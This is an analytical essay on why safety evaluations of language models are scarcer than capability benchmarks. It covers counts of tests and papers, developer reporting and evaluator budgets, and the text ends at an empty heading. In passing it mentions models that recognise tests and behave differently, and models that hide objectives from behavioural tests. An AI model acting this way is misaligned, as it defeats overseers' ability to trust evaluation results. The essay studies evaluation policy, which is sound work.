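# Why AI safety evaluations are undersupplied compared with capability benchmarks

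## The two kinds of test and what undersupply means

Developers test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to learn how well they do useful work and whether they could cause harm. A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that tests useful work in a field such as coding or mathematics. A safety evaluation is any test meant to find out whether or how a model could cause harm. Developers publish capability scores at almost every model launch but publish comparable safety results much less often. Some researchers infer that there are too few safety evaluations, and they tend to blame incentives, since whoever pays for a safety test gets only part of the benefit. The inference may well be right, but "too few" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

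### One test of each kind

SWE-bench is a typical capability benchmark. The model receives the code of a real software project and a problem someone reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and has to write a change that fixes the problem. A program applies the change and runs the project's own tests, so no human has to judge the answer. The score is the percentage of problems for which those tests pass. The original set has 2,294 problems. *The Evals Gap* (2024), an essay by Apollo Research, which builds and runs safety tests, notes that people often use SWE-bench to compare models as software engineers. The readers of the score are programmers choosing a tool, rival developers, and anyone who follows a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score.

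The Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ, is a safety evaluation that looks rather similar from outside. An item might describe an old man and a young man waiting at a repair desk and then ask which of them is bad with computers. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. The scorer counts how often the model gets this right and how many of its wrong answers match the stereotype. The developer's safety staff, outside researchers and, increasingly, regulators read the results. Published results usually appear in the system card (or model card), the document that a developer releases with a model to describe its tests, risks and limits. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) found BBQ in the documentation of two of five large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. They found MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, in the documentation of all five.

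Either kind of test can be first-party, meaning that the model's developer does the testing, or third-party, meaning that anyone else does.

### Three kinds of safety evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help with serious harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity, so a high score is a bad sign. One example in *FUSE* (2026), a framework for combining such tests into a single profile, is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Some testers keep their questions in a private, held-out test set so that developers cannot train on them and nobody can extract dangerous details from them.

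A safeguard evaluation measures whether refusals, filters and other protections hold when someone tries to misuse the model. These protections often fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in production. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, explains why developers should test a model with its protections, to learn whether they work, and without them, to learn how much harm would follow if they failed.

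A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives, rather than what it can do. BBQ is a propensity evaluation because a modern model is able to answer "it does not say", and the tester wants to know whether it will. *PropensityBench* (2025) applies the idea to more serious risks. It sets out a taxonomy of dangerous capabilities, including seven types of self-proliferation that range from situational awareness to survival, and tests how models behave when such capabilities are available to them. Propensity is worth testing alongside capability because, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes, the likelihood of harm depends on both whether a system has a dangerous capability and whether it will use it.

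Dangerous-capability evaluations fit awkwardly in this scheme because they measure capability in the same sense that SWE-bench does. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition in which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This definition covers harmful and beneficial tasks alike. Finding a software flaw, for example, is a skill whether the aim is to repair the flaw or exploit it. A single test can therefore serve as both a capability benchmark and a dangerous-capability evaluation. Developers report scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, as evidence of reasoning, and *FUSE* lists it as a source of expert-level stand-in questions for dangerous knowledge. Apollo Research notes that evaluators also use SWE-bench as a rough measure of whether a model could act autonomously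 or speed up AI research, both of which company safety policies list as risks.

According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), capability assessments have historically been the main focus of safety assessment. If so, a large count of "safety tests" could consist mostly of tests of skill, with few tests of what models tend to do.

### Building, running, publishing and maintaining

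A shortage can occur at four stages in a test's life, and money spent on one stage does little for the others.

Apollo Research estimates that building a single high-quality test suite can take a small team several months of full-time work, and that running evaluations is often only a small fraction of the total effort, perhaps 10%. That figure is one organisation's rough guess from experience, but if it is roughly right, a funder who pays only for test runs leaves most of the work unfunded.

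Once a test exists, somebody has to run it repeatedly as new models appear. A third party may need access that only the developer can grant. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any that outsiders can access.

Developers can run tests without publishing the results. Bengio and colleagues list performance on internal evaluations among the information that developers often do not disclose. FAR.AI reviewed reporting on seven models and systems from the generation of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. It found gaps in what most companies said about testing with and without safeguards, and judged OpenAI's account of o1 the most transparent.

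Maintenance gets the least attention of the four. After SWE-bench came out, researchers found that a significant number of its problems were underspecified or impossible to solve, which made the reported scores misleading. Many skilled software engineers had to check every problem by hand to produce the repaired version, SWE-bench Verified. Even a sound test becomes less useful over time, either because its questions leak into training data, as Prandi and colleagues describe for two mathematics benchmarks, or because most models approach the top score and the test no longer separates them. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being given a safety test and behave differently, so an old test can keep producing reassuring results that are now weak evidence of safety.

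### Public goods in plain words

The usual economic argument for undersupply uses the concept of a public good, which is something that one party can use without using it up and that nobody can easily stop others from using. A published test fits this description because any number of laboratories can run it at once.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a test for biological risk costs a developer $1 million to build. The developer gains $600,000 from it by avoiding a costly mistake. This is the private return, the gain to whoever pays. Rival developers who reuse the test, and members of the public whom it protects, gain another $3 million between them. This is the spillover, the benefit that goes to parties who did not pay. The social return, the gain to everyone including the payer, is $3.6 million. The test is well worth building, but a developer that considers only its private return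 will not build it, because it would lose $400,000. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues make this argument about AI safety as a whole in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*: firms bear the costs but cannot capture the benefits.

Published capability benchmarks are public goods by the same definition, yet people build plenty of them. The public-good argument therefore cannot by itself explain why safety evaluations are scarcer. The private returns must differ too. The argument also needs adjusting for held-out tests, whose owners can exclude others. Economists call these club goods, and Blomquist and colleagues give academic journals as an example.

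### Three claims about "too few"

It helps to give the three claims names.

- The count claim: there are fewer safety evaluations than capability benchmarks.
- The welfare claim: there are fewer safety evaluations than society would benefit from. Some test that nobody builds, runs, publishes or maintains would be worth more to everyone together than it costs.
- The reliance claim: there are fewer safety evaluations than safety policies and laws rely on.

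Having fewer safety evaluations than capability benchmarks does not show that there are too few safety evaluations, though people easily infer one from the other. The right number of safety tests need not equal the right number of coding tests. Perhaps the world has too many capability benchmarks, and a tenth test of school mathematics adds next to nothing. One good safeguard evaluation that every developer ran could be more useful than twenty that nobody used. Equal numbers would not show that the supply of safety evaluations was adequate, either.

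The count also depends heavily on whether we count questions or tests. Prandi and colleagues gathered 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks and classified more than 56,000 of them as measuring discriminatory bias. Of those, 96.4% come from a single test, BBQ, so bias looks like one of the best-covered risks in AI only if we count questions. Their total for MMLU, 115,700 questions, seems to include the practice material distributed with it; the test itself has about 14,000.

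Establishing the welfare claim would require evidence about what particular tests would cost, who would gain from them and how much. That evidence is hard to get, partly because a harm that a test prevents leaves no record. The reliance claim is easier to check because policies and laws set out their requirements in writing. The two claims are still separate, since laws could require a test of little value and omit a very valuable one.

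AI safety policies rely quite heavily on tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, found that the company policies it examined include evaluations meant to draw out a model's full capabilities, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, lists model evaluation as one of five elements in analysing each "systemic" risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

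### The evaluation gap since 2024

Apollo Research made the best-known version of the reliance claim in November 2024, under the name "evals gap". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tied deployment decisions to evaluation results, and the AI Act also relied on them. Some of the necessary tests did not exist. Nobody had yet specified the "high impact capabilities" that the Act referred to, and no complete set of tests could exist for the next tier of Anthropic's safety policy because the company was still defining that tier's thresholds. The existing tests were spot checks that covered few of the ways harm might occur. Apollo expected the gap to widen because more capable models can do more things, testing them requires longer and more complex tasks, and more money depends on the outcome. Most evaluation work rested on voluntary commitments, so there was little incentive to build tests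 or pay for them.

Apollo's evidence on coverage was thin. It came from conversations with developers, academics and government bodies, and Apollo acknowledged that it had not conducted structured interviews. Apollo also builds evaluations, so it stands to gain if people spend more on them. The examples of missing tests are stronger evidence, because anyone could look them up.

Apollo thought that more resources, people and time would solve all of these problems. A month later, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argued instead that evaluations have limits that no effort within the current paradigm can remove. One is that they cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do. Apollo had conceded that nobody yet had a way to set such a bound, so the dispute is over whether anyone will find one. If no one does, extra tests will still catch some dangers,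 but they cannot support a claim that a danger is absent.

Reliance on tests has grown since. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Supply has grown too. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD.AI blog, counts 11 jurisdictions that have followed Britain and the United States in setting up bodies to test AI models. It is less clear whether supply has kept pace with reliance. The Singapore Consensus of June 2025 stated that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". The August 2026 edition repeats the sentence verbatim.

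Prandi and colleagues tried to measure the shortfall against the EU's Code. They had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists, after checking its judgement against a sample of 597 that experts had labelled. Only 17 questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, and 31 concerned offensive cyber skills. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. But the six benchmarks were mostly general, and they did not include tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which the study's own survey of developers lists as in use at OpenAI and Anthropic. The study shows that popular public benchmarks cannot supply the evidence that the Code calls for, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody has built suitable tests.

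The meaning of "evaluation gap" has shifted. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean that test results before deployment do not reliably predict what happens in the real world. They cite a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, while their benchmark scores hardly changed. The OECD.AI post, which reports an emerging consensus that an evaluation gap exists, largely uses the term in this sense, so it would be wrong to cite that consensus as agreement with Apollo about the number of tests.

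Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, are concerned less with how many tests exist than with what tests can verify. They compared what laws and guidelines ask evaluators to show with what outside evaluators have the access to check, and the two did not fully match in any of the seven cases they examined closely. They acknowledge that their coding involves judgement, but their central argument does not depend on it. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model without that objective, so behavioural tests cannot distinguish them, however many are run. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for assessing bias or whether a model has a given capability, so more tests could fix a shortage in those areas.

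## Counting tests, reported results and research papers

Whether there are fewer safety evaluations than capability benchmarks depends on what we count: the results that developers report, the tests that researchers have built or the papers that they write. Developers report far fewer safety results than capability results. Researchers have built plenty of safety benchmarks, although many are narrow or neglected. The number of safety papers is a poor measure of the number of tests, because most of these papers are about something else.

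### Results that developers report

The clearest evidence of a gap comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data about AI from a Stanford University institute. Two of its tables cover the same seven models, all from 2025. One lists nine capability benchmarks, and the other lists nine benchmarks for "responsible AI", a broad label that includes fairness, privacy and factual accuracy as well as safety. A tick means that the developer reported a score for that model on that test. The capability table has 36 ticks out of a possible 63, and the responsible AI table has five.

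| Model | Capability ticks (of 9) | Responsible-AI ticks (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 63) | 36 | 5 |

The four models with the fullest capability reporting have 30 of 36 possible ticks for capability, but only four of 36 for responsible AI. Grok 4.1 has no ticks in either table, which suggests that its developer reported little of anything rather than that it preferred one kind of test. The 2024 and 2025 editions of the Index also flagged the gap between capability and responsible AI reporting.

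A developer with a blank may still have tested its model for safety. Stanford HAI notes that the laboratories run internal evaluations, alignment tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but rarely disclose the results on a common set of benchmarks. For example, a developer that ran its own bias test and described the outcome in a system card would still have a blank beside BBQ.

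The choice of tests also affects the count. MMLU, SWE-bench Verified and a few others have become the standard tests for reporting capability, so a table built around them was bound to fill up. Safety has no equivalent standard, and the responsible-AI list leaves out some tests that developers use, such as those from SecureBio. A better list would probably have more ticks, but it would need many more to close the gap of 36 to five.

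Some of the responsible-AI tests could equally be listed in the capability table. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and a developer can advertise a high score on it as an achievement. WMDP and Cybench, a set of hacking exercises like those in security competitions, can also serve as either kind of test. If we moved all three to the capability table, the number of safety ticks would stay at five or fall.

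Outside evaluators fill few of these gaps. Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena publish widely read comparisons of models, but most of their tests concern reasoning, coding, mathematics or images and other media. Stanford HAI attributes this partly to real difficulty, since a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a diagnostic one. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because tests of refusals and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's protections) apply to most models in much the same way, and developers still vary widely in whether and how they report them.

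So the tables are good evidence of a shortage of published safety results. Anyone comparing these seven models on safety would have almost nothing to work with. But the tables are little help in judging how much testing developers do in private.

### Tests that exist

Researchers who have gone looking for safety benchmarks have found a lot of them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210. They defined AI safety as any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which is broad enough to include jailbreaks, toxic language, social bias and the errors that models make on unfamiliar data. They then sorted the tests by hand according to the kind of risk each one looks for:

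- 170 test for risks that researchers already understand, using triggers prepared in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts.
- 33 search for new examples of a known kind of risk, for instance by automatically altering prompts until one succeeds.
- Five deal with problems that are familiar in machine-learning research but that safety testers seldom consider.
- Two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

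The tests also resemble one another in method. Of the 210, 143 rely on isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer, and 166 reduce safety mainly to a pass-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity. Yu and colleagues warn that their counts indicate trends and are not precise measurements, but a split of 170 to two would still be lopsided if many tests had been miscoded. A developer could run a hundred of these tests and still learn little about how its model behaves over a long task with access to software tools.

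Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and concluded, contrary to claims of undersupply, that the field's main failure is "fragmentation rather than scarcity". Solanke argues that researchers have many tests but no shared language for what the tests measure. For example, three benchmarks in the catalogue report a "safety score", but one records whether the model withheld forbidden information, another averages several aspects of personalised safety with equal weights, and the third uses a weighted measure of medical safety. Similarly, some benchmarks calculate "attack success rate" by counting every successful attack, while others count each attack strategy once. Readers who compare scores with the same name may therefore be comparing different quantities. The argument rests on examples, and Solanke acknowledges that a systematic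 count of these inconsistencies would strengthen it.

Only seven of these 195 tests are in Solanke's "Popular" tier, which requires recognition as a community standard or a strong citation record. The catalogue lists 165 as English-only and 137 as having stale GitHub repositories.

The fragmentation argument is right about the number of tests, but working tests may still be undersupplied. If nobody maintains the code for 137 of the 195 tests, the number that work may be much smaller than the catalogue suggests. Some repositories may work without recent updates, since a fixed list of questions may not need any. Still, *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), an analysis of 31 safety benchmarks, found that only 39% of the repositories ran without modification. Solanke's figures therefore fit a field in which people build many tests but maintain few of them.

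The number of new safety benchmarks may also be falling. Solanke counted a peak of 57 in 2023, followed by an 18% drop in 2024 and a steeper one in 2025. Solanke interprets this as a shift from building tests to curating them, though it could also reflect the time it takes to add recent work to a catalogue. Stanford HAI, by contrast, reports that responsible-AI benchmarking is increasing but not keeping up with the technology.

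The studies that produced the figures of 210 and 195 didn't count capability benchmarks, so we can't use them to tell whether safety tests are outnumbered. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) covered both kinds in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, which describes 283 benchmarks they considered representative. Its tables list 15 under safety, 13 under hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up), six under robustness (steady performance when the input changes), three under data leaks and three under the safety of AI agents. The 18 entries labelled as safety make up about 6% of the survey, and all five groups together make up about 14%, or 40 benchmarks. The larger figure includes IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions precisely, and most people would call that a capability.

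The survey supports the claim that capability benchmarks outnumber safety tests, by a wide margin on either figure. It also suggests that the difference matters less than it appears to, because capability benchmarks cover almost every trade in which somebody might use a model. The other 243 benchmarks include tests of analogue circuit design, electricity dispatch and aviation, and it would be strange if safety tests outnumbered benchmarks with so wide a scope.

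Comparing the 210 safety benchmarks with the 283 in the general survey would overstate the share of safety tests, because Yu and colleagues searched specifically for safety tests, while Ni and colleagues picked representative examples from the whole field. An equally thorough search for capability benchmarks would find many more. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences alone, found by screening 46,114 articles from six venues between 2018 and 2024, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). That total includes safety tests and omits benchmarks published elsewhere, so it is also an imperfect basis for comparison. Among safety benchmarks whose place of publication Solanke could identify, the largest group was preprints that had not been through a conference or journal.

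In the same review, only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so poor methods are not limited to safety. Yu and colleagues found real flaws in safety tests, but without a matching review of capability benchmarks, their findings don't show that safety tests are worse.

All these surveys draw on published work. A held-out biology test that its owner never describes in public will not appear in any of them, so the surveys probably undercount dangerous-capability evaluations in particular.

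### What tests labelled "safety" measure

All the counts so far classify tests by their labels, without checking what the tests measure. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether tests labelled as safety tests measure anything beyond a model's general ability. If they don't, a developer can raise safety scores by training a larger model and present the increase as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

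They began by giving each model a single score for general capability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put every benchmark on the same scale, with a mean of zero and a variance of one. Call this table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. If PC₁ is that list of weights, the score of model i is

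capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

We multiply each of the model's standardised results by that benchmark's weight and add up the products. The resulting score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, with safety scored so that higher always meant safer. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 100% when they are identical, around zero when they are unrelated and negative when more capable models do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

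The published correlations with general capability were 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Both tests were supposed to measure alignment with human preferences, but they were about as closely related to general capability as ordinary capability benchmarks are. Their scores also correlated with the computing power used in training, at 79.8% and 61.5%, so a developer could expect to improve them just by spending more on training.

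These two are easy cases. Few people today would call MT-Bench a safety test, and Ni and colleagues file it under language ability, so removing it would not change their count of safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues' broader findings matter more. They report that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability and that it is hard to predict which ones will not. Someone therefore has to run models to find out which tests on a list of 210 measure something separate from capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

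Counting only the tests that have a low correlation with capability would include some bad tests and exclude some useful ones. A test that produced random numbers would be counted, for example. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, so a test of accident-proneness might follow capability closely and still measure something that matters for safety, although it could not show that anyone's safety work had made a difference. The filter is least suitable for dangerous-capability evaluations, which are meant to track capability. A test of hazardous knowledge, scored so that higher means safer, should have a strongly negative correlation, and excluding it for that reason would remove the kind of test on which company safety policies depend most.

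Two years later, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) took up a broader version of the question in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks. They compared benchmarks with one another rather than using a single score for general capability, so the study was not a replication. They reasoned that two tests of bias should rank models in much the same order, and that a test of reasoning should rank them less similarly.

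Safety benchmarks often failed the first of these checks. Rankings on tests meant to measure the same thing were often only weakly related. Either some of the tests do not measure what they are meant to, or their designers meant different things by a word such as "bias", and the correlations alone cannot show which. Capability benchmarks had trouble with the second check. Rankings on a reasoning test often matched those on a knowledge test as closely as those on another reasoning test. In some cases, sharing a format, such as multiple choice, made the rankings on two tests more similar than sharing a subject did.

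One of BBQ's scores is plain accuracy, and models' ranking on this score was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for recent commercial models. A tick beside BBQ in the AI Index may therefore be better evidence of how well a model reasons than of whether it is biased.

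If many capability benchmarks measure nearly the same thing, their number overstates how much they measure. Safety tests with the same label seem to overlap less, so each may add more. The gap in distinct measurements would then be smaller than the gap in the number of named tests. But if the safety tests disagree because some of them don't work, their number is inflated too. The study left out private tests, tests that need human judges and tests with more than one exchange, so it has little bearing on the more elaborate dangerous-capability evaluations.

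### Safety's share of research papers

Several groups have counted safety papers, and their results range from 0.3% to 12.5% of the total. Most of the spread comes from differences in what they count as safety and which papers they include in the total.

The lowest recent figure comes from *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO trained a classifier to find safety research in a very large database of academic articles. Even with a deliberately broad definition of safety, it found that only about 2% of AI research qualified, or some 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023. The share is low because the total is so large. If 45,000 articles are 2%, the database holds more than two million AI articles, most of them presumably from outside the leading conferences and laboratories. Safety research grew by 312% over the period, but the rest of AI research was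 growing too. The data end in 2023 and cover only articles with English titles and abstracts.

The results differ for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS alone, three of the most prestigious machine-learning conferences. Using titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 to 2026 as AI safety. AI safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. The definition of AI safety was fairly narrow, because papers on fairness, explainability and truthfulness went into separate categories, and the boundaries between categories were fuzzy.

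Stanford HAI searched for keywords instead. It found that responsible-AI papers made up about 8% of those accepted in 2025 at each of four general conferences, the same three and AAAI. That looks like confirmation, but the two counts disagree about the trend. The language-model classifier found growth of more than 25 times since 2019, and Stanford HAI describes the share as flat over the same period. (Even "flat" needs a qualification, because AAAI's share fell from about 13% to 8% in a single year.)

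The most likely explanation is that the two methods counted different papers. Stanford HAI's keyword search included privacy, fairness and transparency, which were established topics by 2019. The classifier excluded most of that work and included newer subjects that hardly existed then. If the keyword search had also caught all the newer work, its broader category should have come out well above 8%. It probably missed much of that work, which would make the agreement on 8% largely a coincidence.

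The highest share, 12.5%, comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a Social Science Research Council working paper by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025). They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With help from a language model, they classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. Counting reliability research along with safety research raises the share, and so does leaving out papers from other institutions or on other kinds of AI.

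| Papers in the total | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI research of all kinds, 2018 to 2023 | Anything commonly linked to AI safety or security | About 2% |
| Papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Safety, without fairness, explainability or truthfulness | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
| Papers accepted at four general conferences, 2025 | Security, safety, privacy, fairness and transparency | About 8% |
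| Generative-AI papers from 11 leading institutions, 2020 to early 2025 | Safety and reliability | 12.5% |

Strauss and colleagues also report companies and universities separately, though their totals add up to 9,439 only if we add the safety papers to the row for all generative-AI papers. On that reading, safety and reliability account for about 15% of the companies' papers and about 12% of the universities'. We might expect the reverse if commercial pressure crowds out safety research, but these shares cover only published work. Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly withhold their findings. If companies withhold capability research more than safety research, the safety share of their published papers will rise even if they do no additional safety work.

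The same difficulty affects comparisons of individual companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post, used a language model to classify 59 items from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index by title alone. The estimated safety share fell over time at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. The Anthropic result surprised the author, who suggests that the company may have done as much safety research as before while its product teams published more. The method also counts a blog post and an academic paper equally, although the paper may have taken far more work. Because the sample is small and the model saw only titles, the trends are suggestive at best.

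None of these shares alone can show that safety research is undersupplied, because nobody has established what the right share would be. The conference figures suggest that researchers are not ignoring the subject, but they would be evidence against a shortage of evaluations only if a fair proportion of the papers were about evaluation.

### Papers about evaluation

The conference data allow a rough check. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, the classifier assigned 657 to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 to methods for training models to behave well. It assigned only 55 (2.4%) to dangerous-capability evaluations, or about one in every thousand of all the papers the conferences accepted.

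This figure is too low for evaluation as a whole. Another 286 papers were about red-teaming, which often amounts to testing safeguards, and counting them all raises evaluation's share of the safety papers to about 15%. Some of the 34 papers on scheming and deception probably report propensity evaluations as well. But many red-teaming papers propose a new attack without providing a test that others can reuse. Safety research therefore grew from 0.3% to 8.3% of accepted papers mostly through other kinds of safety work, and this growth does not prove that the supply of evaluations has caught up.

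The 55 papers aren't a measure of how much dangerous-capability testing goes on, either. Conference proceedings leave out system cards, reports, blog posts and preprints, where developers and specialist testers publish much of this work. Tests with questions too hazardous to release are also awkward to submit to a conference.

Strauss and colleagues found that corporate safety research, by contrast, was increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluating models before release. Much less of it dealt with what happens once people use the product. In a keyword search, only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers addressed a group of topics that included persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and hallucination. By this measure, evaluation before release is one of the better-supplied parts of corporate safety research. Coverage is thinnest for harms that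 appear after release, and the companies hold most of the data that outside researchers would need to study them.

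## Counting the money and who provides it

The organisations outside AI companies that test their models have small budgets. Three of them, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart and METR, have roughly $100 million a year between them, about four-fifths of it from the British government. Funding for outside safety testing is better compared with funding for outside capability benchmarks than with the hundreds of billions that companies invest in AI. The gap is then much smaller, and capability benchmarks may not receive more money than safety testing.

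### Government budgets

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and tests leading models before their release. In its research plans to 2030, DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the four years after that, but warns that actual spending may differ. DSIT intended the money to maintain AISI's current operations, though inflation would reduce what a fixed £60 million a year could buy.

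A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, a 50% increase on the £240 million planned for the four years to 2030. The announcement gives no period for the new money, but spread over three years it would raise the annual budget to about £100 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate AISI's existing £60 million a year is worth about $80 million.

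Only part of this pays for tests. The AI Security Institute also advises policymakers, carries out research into solutions and has more than £15 million in grant funding. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes one of the institute's grant programmes, which offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 for work on problems such as misuse and human oversight. Some of those projects may have produced evaluations, but DSIT gives one figure for the whole institute, so we can't separate spending on tests from the rest.

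The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the baseline at $11 million and describes a request to raise it to $28 million in fiscal 2027, which Congress would have to approve. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would cost.

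In November 2026 the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had an allocation of $10 million a year. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), gives that figure and puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The British budget converts to $80 million, which suggests that one-eighth is closer.

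CAISI's budget isn't all for safety evaluation either. Gates and Szakal would spend part of the increase on testing for cybersecurity and chemical or biological threats, and part on speeding up global adoption of American AI and analysing Chinese models.

### Donations and industry pledges

METR publishes more about its income than most testers do. Its 2024 tax filing, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, records revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million. Unlike the government figures, these are reported income and spending, though they are two years old. American charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the year the donor commits to it, so the $5.4 million surplus doesn't show that METR had more money than it could use.

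The first large institutional grant to METR came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations* puts the total award at about $38 million, of which METR was to receive about $17 million. PulseAugur's text is an AI-generated summary of METR's own announcement, so these amounts are somewhat uncertain. The money was for developing and using methods to assess what AI systems can do autonomously, which is evaluation work. METR's wider budget also covers other work; its *Why donate?* lists, for example, a randomised trial of whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster.

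AI companies also fund grants. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund for independent safety research, including evaluations. Those companies and several philanthropists committed more than $10 million in total, which is about one year of CAISI's budget.

| Recipient | Amount | Kind of figure | What it pays for |
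|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2026/27 | £60m | Planned budget | Testing, policy advice, research and grants |
| AISI, announced October 2026 | £120m extra | Pledge, no period given | Testing, research and technical standards |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10m | Budget | Testing, standards and related research |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 | $28m | Request to Congress | The same, on a larger scale |
| METR, 2024 | $8.2m | Money spent | Mostly measuring what AI agents can do |
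| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | Over $10m | Pledge | Safety research, including evaluations |

Adding up the rows would give a misleading total. Some cover one year and others several, and some of the money appears twice because METR lists AISI among its donors. The opening figure of $100 million counts only AISI's and CAISI's annual budgets and METR's spending. It includes work that isn't evaluation and leaves out all other testers, such as Apollo Research and the government institutes outside Britain and America.

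### Why the usual ratio misleads

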